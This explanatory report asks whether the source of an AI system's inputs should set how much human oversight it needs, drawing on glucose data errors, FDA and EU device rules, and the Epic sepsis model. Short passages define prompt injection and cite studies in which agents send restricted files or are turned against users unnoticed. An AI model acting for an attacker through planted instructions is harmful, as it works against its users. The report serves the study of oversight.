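# Does the source of an AI system's inputs change how much oversight it needs?

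## Where inputs come from and what oversight means

AI systems act on inputs from sources such as cameras, hospital databases and typed messages. The people who oversee these systems try to catch wrong actions before they do harm, or soon after. Their time is limited, so regulators, hospitals and companies have to decide where to focus it. They could base this decision on the source of the inputs, since a camera fails for different reasons than a typed message does. Whether they should is an open question in medicine, driving and the design of language-model agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as send email or edit files.

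Suppose that insulin-dosing software receives a blood glucose value of 5.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A value below 4.0 counts as hypoglycaemia, which is blood glucose low enough to need treatment. The 5.8 may have come from a sensor on the patient's arm, from a nurse who copied it from a meter into a chart, or from the patient, who typed it into a message. The software calculates the same dose in each case.

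One fault can make many sensors wrong at once. In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which were giving glucose readings that were too low. Someone who believes a falsely low reading may eat sugar they do not need or skip a dose of insulin. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

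For some months in 2019 and 2020, glucose meters at the Royal Melbourne Hospital uploaded every reading automatically while nurses still copied the readings onto paper charts. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compares the two records. Of 4,391 readings over two months, 558 (13%) were copied incorrectly and another 325 were missing from the chart. About half of the incorrect values were off by 0.4 mmol/L or more, enough to matter for treatment. Of 378 tests for ketones, acids that build up when the body is short of insulin, 153 never reached the chart. All 153 were normal, so staff seem to have recorded the results that mattered to them.

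Inputs can also come from patients' own reports. At a ski camp in New Zealand, 20 teenagers with diabetes told staff their blood glucose readings, not knowing that staff would later download the meters. In *Accuracy of verbal self-reported blood glucose in teenagers with type I diabetes*, Chae, Reith and colleagues (2014) found that 53 of 394 reports (13.5%) were wrong, and that 30 of the 53 had no corresponding test. The researchers suspected that some campers had claimed a low reading to get sweets.

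The nurses' charts and the teenagers' reports had almost the same error rate, but the studies are too different, and the camp too small, to make much of the match. The errors also have little in common, because people miscopy readings by accident but invent them for a purpose. The error rate can vary widely within one kind of source. Five of the 20 campers produced 39 of the 53 errors. In a Rwandan trial, *Feasibility and effectiveness of self-monitoring of blood glucose among insulin-dependent patients*, only 55.3% of the entries in patients' logbooks matched their meters.

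### Provenance and its kinds

Computer scientists call this kind of background *provenance*. *PROV-DM*, a technical standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data", which others can use to judge how far to trust the data. *Input provenance* applies the idea to a system in use, and covers where an input came from, who could have written or altered it, and what happened to it on the way to the system.

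Three broad kinds of source recur in this report. *Sensor data* are measurements taken directly from the world, such as camera images or a glucose trace. A *curated record* is data that people or institutions have entered, selected or checked, such as a hospital record or a map. US medical-device law makes its own distinction between signals and records. The third kind is text, and it matters who wrote it. *User-supplied text* is whatever text the user gives the system, and *third-party text* is text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, such as a web page or an incoming email.

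These kinds of input overlap. A CT scan starts as sensor data and becomes a stored record in the hospital's archive, where different people can access it. A street photograph may include text on a sign. A user who pastes in a stranger's email supplies words they didn't write. A patient may even have altered the data downloaded from a device. *Exploring the motivations behind misreporting self-measured blood glucose in adolescents* lists the manipulation of insulin-pump data among the ways young patients misreport. It is therefore more useful to treat provenance as a history than as a single category. Some agent designs keep a brief form of this history by attaching an integrity label, which marks whether the source is trusted.

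### Fault, shift and tampering

An input can mislead a system because of a fault, a change in the world, or deliberate manipulation. *Faults and noise* are the familiar case, and both sensors and hand-copied records are highly vulnerable to them. For example, a sensor may read low, or a tired nurse may transpose two digits.

*Distribution shift* is a change that makes the inputs in use differ from those the system was built and tested on. It can happen even when every individual value is correct. For example, software might be developed on the Melbourne paper charts, where a blank in the ketone column nearly always meant a normal result. If the hospital then starts uploading every test automatically, a blank comes to mean that nobody tested, but the software still treats it as a normal result. Records are especially prone to this because they reflect the habits of the institution that keeps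 them, and those habits change. It also affects sensors, such as when a camera is moved somewhere with different weather.

*Deliberate tampering* requires a person with a motive and access. Tampering with scans or sensor readings usually requires access to the hospital's network or being near the device, while tampering with text may require only an email address. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. The attack is indirect when the instructions are in third-party content. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of a grant application, which the applicant writes and the funder's model reads. Third-party text is the most exposed source because strangers write it and the model receives it through the same channel as its instructions.

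Computer security has long distinguished accident from intent. In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst moment.

### What people do when they oversee

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when needed, to make harm less likely or less severe. This definition covers very different jobs. A regulator may review a system before it is sold. A person may have to agree to a given action before the system carries it out, which is *human approval*. The system may request help when it reaches the limit of its abilities. People may also monitor it after the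 fact, looking for patterns across many actions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains a common shorthand for human oversight. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when watching and stepping in for exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting goals and reviewing overall performance. Each role catches different errors. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, while a developer watches results over many patients for signs of drift. The radiologist might never notice the drift, and the developer would catch an error in that report too late to help the patient. Relying on a system to request help also has a weakness, since it will not do so when it fails to detect its own failure.

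A person overseeing an AI system will not necessarily catch its mistakes. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what a machine says without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who corrected an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The most advanced programmers among them did better, but still succeeded in only 57% of tasks. In most of the failed tasks, people were confident that the code was right.

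### When a review is worth its cost

A rough test helps in comparing the cases. It is this reference's own aid, not a published standard. Reviewing an action before it happens pays when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the input leads to a wrong action, *d* the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of one review. Take a loss of $20,000, a reviewer who catches half the errors, and a cost of $2 per review. Then d × L is $10,000, and review pays once p exceeds 2/10,000, or one wrong action in 5,000.

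Similar reasoning was applied earlier to factory inspection. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one part (c) by the cost of letting a defective one through (L), and inspecting every part if the share of defectives exceeds the result. The factor d adds an allowance for inspectors who miss things. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of a missed defect is hard to estimate, as L is here. For agents that work through many steps, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a fuller model that includes the time people spend confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In their trial with 48 people, checks along the way cut total task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, so a well-placed review can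 save some of the time it takes.

The source of an input affects the need for oversight first through p, the chance of a wrong action. *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors* (Sowan, Vera and colleagues, 2019) examined an American intensive care unit where staff copied glucose values by hand. It traced 30 wrong insulin doses to copying errors in 5,049 tests, or one in 168. With d and c as above, checking each value would be worthwhile if a wrong dose cost more than about $670. A direct link from meter to record would remove most of that p and much of the case for checking. The chance of a wrong action can be far lower than the chance of a wrong input. In the unit's electronic chart, 242 errors led to only 24 wrong doses, because most of the errors were too small to change the dose.

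This reasoning assumes that p stays constant. Papadakis, a quality engineer who studied Deming's rule in the 1980s, pointed out that the rule depends on a process under continuous statistical control, with no batches from a period when the process had gone wrong. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. A thousand harmless emails are weak evidence that the next one is safe if the sender has been waiting until the agent has access to the payroll. For an action that an attacker has targeted, the cautious choice is to set p close to 1, which makes the $2 review worth its cost for any potential loss above $4.

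Provenance also changes d, because people can check some inputs and not others. A patient who doubts a glucose sensor can prick a finger and use a meter, as the FDA advises when readings do not match symptoms, but nobody can re-measure last month's glucose. With agents, much depends on what the reviewer sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the request does not show that the file contains raw invoice rows the user had said to withhold. Reviewers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt (d = 0.45), and 24% when the screen also showed the user's restriction and how the file was produced (d = 0.76).

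At $2 a review, that improvement would move the threshold from one wrong action in 4,500 to one in 7,600. But the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and if the cost doubles along with the time, the threshold becomes about one in 3,800. Reviewers with the fuller screen also refused more harmless requests (14% against 8%), and c should include those refusals. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than most reviewers would see at work, so reviewers are probably less vigilant on the job. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them.

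Lastly, provenance affects c, because errors from a common source tend to arrive together. The Abbott fault involved about 3 million sensors, as HealthDay reported in *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* (2025). A clinic with time for twenty extra checks a day cannot do two thousand without overtime or delay. If the cost of a check rises to $10, the threshold in the worked example goes from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Dose-by-dose approval is therefore poorly suited to such a fault. Abbott had patients look up their sensor's serial number, a record of provenance that could identify affected sensors when thousands of separate reviews could not.

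One view is that oversight should depend on the source of an input. The factories in Baudin's account work this way, accepting parts from trusted suppliers unopened and inspecting every part from a supplier they do not trust. A rival view is that oversight should depend on the possible harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes this approach and would fit human decisions to the "risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". In the terms of the test, the two views disagree about whether p, d and c differ enough between sources, and stay stable enough, to justify setting oversight by source, or whether L is the only quantity that anyone can estimate in advance.

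## How US and European law treat the source of a system's inputs

Medical-device law offers an example of each view. In the United States, the kind of input that software reads can determine whether the FDA regulates it. In the European Union, regulation depends mainly on how much harm patients could suffer if the software is wrong. Both sets of rules mostly cover review before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who oversee a system while it is in use, and these also depend mainly on the potential for harm.

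### The four American criteria

A company that sells a medical device in the US must follow FDA rules, which for many products include a review before sale. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016 Congress narrowed this definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) exempts some *clinical decision support software*, which helps people make decisions about care, for example by warning a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs.

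The exemption has four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guide to them. Software must meet all four, and what counts is the use its maker intends:

1. *Input.* The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system" (equipment that measures the body).
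2. *Information.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. *Advice.* It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. *Review.* It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when they decide about a patient.

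Failing the input criterion is enough to make software a device. A program that analyses a CT scan is a device even if it only makes suggestions to a radiologist who has plenty of time to consider them. A similar program that analyses the radiologist's written report can be exempt.

Several pairs of examples in the guidance keep the software's purpose the same and change only the input. The FDA does not actively oversee a program that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device that the agency intends to regulate. The same happens to a program that drafts treatment plans for cognitive impairment once it starts to analyse PET scans.

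Potential harm also matters in American law, mostly at a later stage. The FDA sorts devices by risk and chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software. Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation, after public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It required the FDA to study the exempt software too, which led to the agency's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024).

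### Signals, patterns and medical information

The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced one from 2022. It does not bind the agency or the public, but it shows where the FDA thinks the boundary lies.

A *signal* can be the chemical or optical response inside a blood test, before software turns it into a result. It can also be a measurement that equipment takes from the body, often continuously, such as the voltage from heart electrodes. A *pattern* consists of multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. The FDA's examples are the waveform of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a genetic sequence and the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally do not make a pattern. A *medical image* is any image that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if the person who took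 it had no medical purpose.

*Medical information* is the kind of information that clinicians use in a patient's care and might discuss with each other or with the patient. It covers symptoms, diagnoses, discharge summaries, laboratory results and the written report of a scan. Results from other devices also count if those devices were used according to their FDA-required labelling.

Data can therefore move from one legal category to another as people and machines process it. Suppose a laboratory sequences a lung tumour. Software that reads the sequencer's file of genetic variants and recommends approved treatments is a device, because the FDA regards the file as a pattern. If a doctor instead types in the result of an FDA-authorised test for a particular mutation, software that lists the matching treatments can be exempt. Both inputs describe the tumour's genes, but in the second case an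 authorised test has already interpreted the genetic data.

How many measurements make a pattern is harder to say. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and a continuous one, and relies on examples:

| Input | Category in the FDA's examples |
|---|---|
| One blood glucose result from a laboratory | Medical information |
| Average number of steps walked per day | Medical information |
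| Daily results of a basic metabolic panel (a common blood test) | Medical information |
| Daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from a wearable | Medical information |
| Repeated results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, over 24 hours | Pattern |
| Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen | Pattern |
| Glucose monitor readings every 30 minutes | Pattern |
| Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats | Pattern |

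The FDA's boundary for exempting software from device regulation seems to fall between data collected once a day and data collected several times a day. Daily data does not guarantee an exemption, though. A program that predicts heart failure admissions from daily wearable data is still a device, because the FDA considers that decision too urgent.

The FDA's new version differs less from the 2022 one than its wording might suggest. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the passage on patterns as more a clarification than a real change, since the earlier version already mentioned the continuum. The FDA did loosen its definition of medical information, which in 2022 covered only what normally comes up in a clinical conversation. Now information can qualify even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support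 its relevance and people can understand it in context.

The agency also says it will not enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Even so, the law firm Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

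### One glucose result and a glucose trace

The FDA's examples of exempt programs include one that reads a laboratory glucose result and a diagnosis of prediabetes from a patient's record and gives the doctor a list of next steps, such as more frequent visits or a referral. It meets the input criterion because the glucose result is a single measurement, and the result and the diagnosis are both medical information. It meets the advice criterion because it offers options to a professional. The exemption also requires it to meet the review criterion, which it does if the doctor can see which result it used and how it applied the guideline, and has time to think about both.

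If the program used two weeks of readings from a glucose monitor instead of the laboratory result, it would be a device, even if it gave the same advice, left the doctor as much time, and explained its advice better. The readings are a pattern, so the program would fail the input criterion. It would also fail the information criterion, because the FDA treats patterns and medical information as separate kinds of input.

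In a more urgent example from the FDA, software checks a glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes for signs of hypoglycaemia and notifies the clinician. This software also has problems with the advice and review criteria, because it gives a specific output and supports a decision that cannot wait.

Software that reads only records can also count as a device if it is used in urgent situations. If the first program used the single laboratory result to raise an alarm about a life-threatening condition, it would meet the criterion on inputs but fail the one on advice or the one on review. The FDA treats software that uses hospital records to raise sepsis alarms as a device.

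Regulation also depends on who uses the program. The FDA describes one that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from the patient's carbohydrate intake, glucose level and planned exercise. Under the guidance, this program is a device because it advises a patient rather than a professional and because the decision is urgent, not because of its inputs. The FDA would therefore regulate it whether a glucose level of 5.8 mmol/L came from a meter or from the patient's memory.

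### Why it matters whether a clinician can check

The input criterion makes most sense alongside the review criterion. Exempt software can reach patients without the FDA having examined it, so the clinician is the main remaining safeguard. Clinicians can fill that role only if they can reach their own judgement from the same information. A doctor can interpret a potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L and compare it with a guideline, but could not work through two weeks of glucose readings or a genetic sequence in an ordinary appointment. On this argument, somebody should test how software interprets such data before the software goes on sale. The law in effect treats *d*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, as high for records and low for signals.

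The FDA's advice on the review criterion fits this reading. The agency recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain how users should obtain them and set requirements for data quality. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up. It shows the doctor the data's provenance, including when and how it collected the steps, how many days are missing and whether the counts varied widely.

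A contrasting example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and it uses only medical information for non-urgent decisions. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record it used or which variables most influenced its suggestion.

The other requirement is enough time to check the recommendation. The FDA says that automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because no alert appeared. It considers the bias worse in urgent situations, when people have little time to consider other information, but it supports this with only one 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions. Lack of time is also not the only problem. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people could read the defective code, and most still failed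 to fix it. Clinicians may likewise fail to check a recommendation even when they are shown the basis for it.

Another plausible explanation for the input criterion is that Congress wanted to preserve the FDA's existing oversight of software that analyses images and signals, while keeping the agency away from software that resembles a reference book. The FDA notes that it has regulated the first kind for many years. The FDA regulates the products doctors use, but American states license doctors and regulate how they practise. A program that helps a doctor match a chart to a guideline is close to medical practice, which the states regulate.

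### Does the line follow error?

A clinician's ability to check an input only partly explains which software is exempt. Cardiologists read ECG waveforms and radiologists read scans, yet the input criterion has no exception for software meant for such experts. The FDA calls the five heartbeat intervals in its example a pattern because of the sampling frequency, even though they cover about four seconds at 75 beats a minute and a doctor could compare the five numbers at a glance. A week of daily basic metabolic panels, which usually have eight values each, gives a doctor 56 numbers to look at, yet the FDA's example of software that interprets those results is exempt.

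The line depends even less on how accurate the inputs are. Under the American rule, the glucose values that nurses miscopied in Melbourne would still be medical information, just as correct ones would. A reading from a well-tested glucose monitor may be closer to the truth, but software that analyses a series of these readings is a device.

A defender of the rule could reply that the FDA is concerned with mistakes that the software adds. Turning a waveform into a diagnosis takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, while looking up a potassium level in a guideline takes few. That is a good reason to test the first kind of software more thoroughly. But the patient's total risk of a wrong action also depends on mistakes that were already in the record.

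The review criterion offers limited protection against those earlier mistakes, because the doctor mostly checks the reasoning and has to take the inputs on trust. If a nurse writes 8.5 in place of 5.8, the doctor can still confirm that the advice follows from 8.5. The value is neither missing nor obviously corrupted, so nothing would prompt the software to flag it. An intruder who alters a record would presumably choose a plausible number to avoid a flag.

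People can reasonably object that the American rule is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. FDA Law Blog reports that the 2022 reading of medical information "raised eyebrows", and Congress's criterion doesn't mention clinical conversations. The rule also looks too strict when the FDA regulates software that uses the five heartbeat intervals only to suggest a follow-up test. It looks too loose for software that reads error-prone records and gives advice that a busy doctor will probably accept. The objection that the rule is too loose is more serious, because an exempt product may never face an outside test that could reveal the problem.

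### Rule 11 and the harm a decision can do

European law classifies medical software first by the decisions it informs. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves, but higher classes need an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

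The clause on monitoring comes closest to a rule about inputs, but it still sets the class by the danger to the patient. The class does not in itself depend on whether a diagnosis came from a waveform or a typed record.

US and European law can rank the same kinds of software in opposite orders. In examples from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, an app to diagnose sleep apnoea is in class IIa or higher, and an app that helps choose cancer drugs and calculate their doses is in class III. In the US, software that diagnoses sleep apnoea from breathing patterns can't be exempt because of the input it uses. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs from a patient's diagnosis and demographics can be exempt if the doctor can review the studies behind the ranking. The examples don't match exactly, because calculating a dose goes further than ranking drugs, but the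 European order makes more sense if the aim is to examine the most dangerous mistakes first.

Rule 11 may soon change. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would amend the device rules. Software would be in class I by default, and only products that guide care in "serious" or "critical" situations would go into a higher class (Simmons & Simmons, *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*). Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The member states have taken their own position.

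Lawyers disagree about how much the proposed revision of Rule 11 would change. Gleiss Lutz calls it a fundamental break with the current, heavily criticised rule, which leaves virtually no software in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to remain in class IIa or above. The effect depends on what "serious" and "critical" mean. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) finds that the wording leaves too much room for interpretation, and the industry association COCIR makes a similar complaint in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*.

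Other critics think the reform goes too far. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection companies, welcomes progress on the reform but warns that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Some of its members have a commercial interest because they carry out such checks. The concern still has a basis, because software that drops to class I no longer needs an outside assessor.

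### Human oversight under the AI Act

Rule 11 governs what happens before sale. The AI Act also governs what people must do while a system is in use, if the system is *high-risk*. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside assessment under EU product law.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must design a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice unexpected behavior, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the FDA treats as a reason to regulate software used for urgent decisions.

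The article does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test matters because a system with a stop button and a warning about automation bias might pass a checklist even if its overseers rarely notice errors.

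Because the AI Act relies on product law, a change to Rule 11 could also affect oversight under the Act. If a program moved into class I, it would no longer need a notified body for its device assessment. It could then stop being high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act's oversight duties would no longer apply. The Commission's proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which may further change how the Act covers medical devices.

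### Where the AI Act looks at inputs

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a duty for *deployers*, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals or employers. Under paragraph 4, they must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control those data. This mainly guards against distribution shift. For example, a hospital that changed how it recorded ketone tests would have reason to check whether its software could still interpret a blank.

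The duty to check inputs is weaker against deliberate tampering, because altered data can look representative and a deployer has little control over an email from a stranger. The Act handles attacks mostly through separate cybersecurity requirements, which apply to the system's design. The duty therefore covers a hospital's own records better than it covers third-party text.

The Act is strictest about *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, such as by matching faces on camera to a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer caught half of the wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch three-quarters. In practice, they may catch fewer because both may misjudge the same blurred image.

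The stated reason for this rule is harm, although it looks like a rule about a source. Recital 73 of the Act cites the significant consequences of an incorrect match. The rule also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, even though those systems can use the same kind of face image. The exceptions fit the argument from harm less well. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can be especially serious because it may lead to an arrest.

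The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a recent amendment to the Act, lists separate codes for AI systems that process structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video. The codes define which systems an assessment body is competent to examine, but they do not set the amount of oversight. The separate codes reflect the fact that an expert in medical images may be a poor judge of software that processes text. Generative AI has a single code regardless of input, which is a crude category for models that can take in all of these types at once.

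None of these oversight and input duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

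### The legal case for setting oversight by harm

The best argument for the European approach is that a regulator has to decide before anyone knows how often a product will fail. Makers declare what their software is for, and a regulator can estimate the worst likely outcome from that. The quality of the inputs is harder to predict, because it varies between hospitals and even between patients, as it did among the teenagers at the ski camp. It can also change after the product goes on sale.

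A rule based on harm also works better for systems with mixed inputs. Many systems combine sensor data, records and text, and a rule based on sources must specify which ones count. In the US one regulated input is enough, so a program that reads fifty laboratory results and one scan is a device because of the scan. This test is simple to apply, but it gives the same result however little the scan affects the advice.

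Source rules can also reward companies for splitting up their products. A company might use one program to reduce a sensor's measurements to a daily average, and sell another that gives advice based on the average. The second program might then be exempt, even though the two together pose much the same risk to the patient as a single product would. The FDA limits this tactic by treating heartbeat intervals as a pattern even when software takes them from a medical record. Rule 11 depends on how dangerous the final decision is, and splitting the product would not reduce that danger.

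Companies can also try to avoid a harm rule by understating the purpose of their software. The larger weakness is that severity is a poor guide to what an overseer should do. A misaligned scanner and a forged laboratory result might lead to the same fatal dose, but recalibrating the scanner will not reveal the forgery. Severity can also fail to distinguish between products. If almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above, as Solicitors Journal expects, a regulator with limited staff needs another way to decide which products to examine most closely. An obvious candidate is how often their inputs are wrong.

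## Sepsis alerts computed from hospital records

Software that uses hospital records can make mistakes even when every entry is accurate. The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious.

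### How the model raises an alert

The first version of the model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item of patient information by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 100, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Epic set the weights using records from three health care organisations, which it has not named. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

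The model takes its inputs from the patient's electronic record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the second version's inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. Some of these, such as blood pressure, are measurements of the body, while others are in the record only because a clinician made a decision. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors give them mostly to patients they already suspect of having an infection.

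### The Michigan validation

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an *external validation*, a test by outsiders on patients whose data was not used to build the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The Michigan researchers measured how well the scores separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, using the usual measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

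Other measures depend on the threshold. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its *sensitivity*), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its *positive predictive value*). It flagged 18% of all hospital stays.

At these rates, 1,000 admissions would include about 66 cases of sepsis, and 181 patients would trigger at least one alert. Of these patients, 22 would have sepsis and 159 would not. The other 44 patients with sepsis would never trigger an alert.

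Even the figure of 22 overstates the help to staff, who were already treating most of those patients. In the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, and staff would have to check roughly 38 flagged patients to find one who might have been treated sooner because of an alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

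Epic disputed the conclusions. It said that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic is right about the threshold. A higher one would cut the 159 false alarms, but it would also leave more than 44 cases without an alert, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The South Carolina result is more relevant to patients, although an association does not establish that the alerts saved lives.

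Part of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Medical Xpress that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably when payment for sepsis differed from payment for other causes of death. A model can therefore look accurate when tested against billing codes and still be poor at finding patients who need treatment.

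### Records of what clinicians did

Hospital records reflect how staff responded to patients as well as the patients' health. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predicted whether 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. For each of 272 types of test, they built one simple statistical model using the result and another using the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same type. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either kind of information improved the prediction.

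In one example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so a test at that hour is a sign of concern even when the result is normal.

Agniel and colleagues made their models deliberately crude, and the body's daily rhythms may explain some of the pattern, so their figures don't show how far any particular sepsis model relies on timing. They do show that a model could learn a great deal from clinicians' behaviour without anyone intending it to. That can help a researcher judge how ill a group of patients was, but it is much less useful in a warning system, because the clinicians who receive the warning already know what they ordered.

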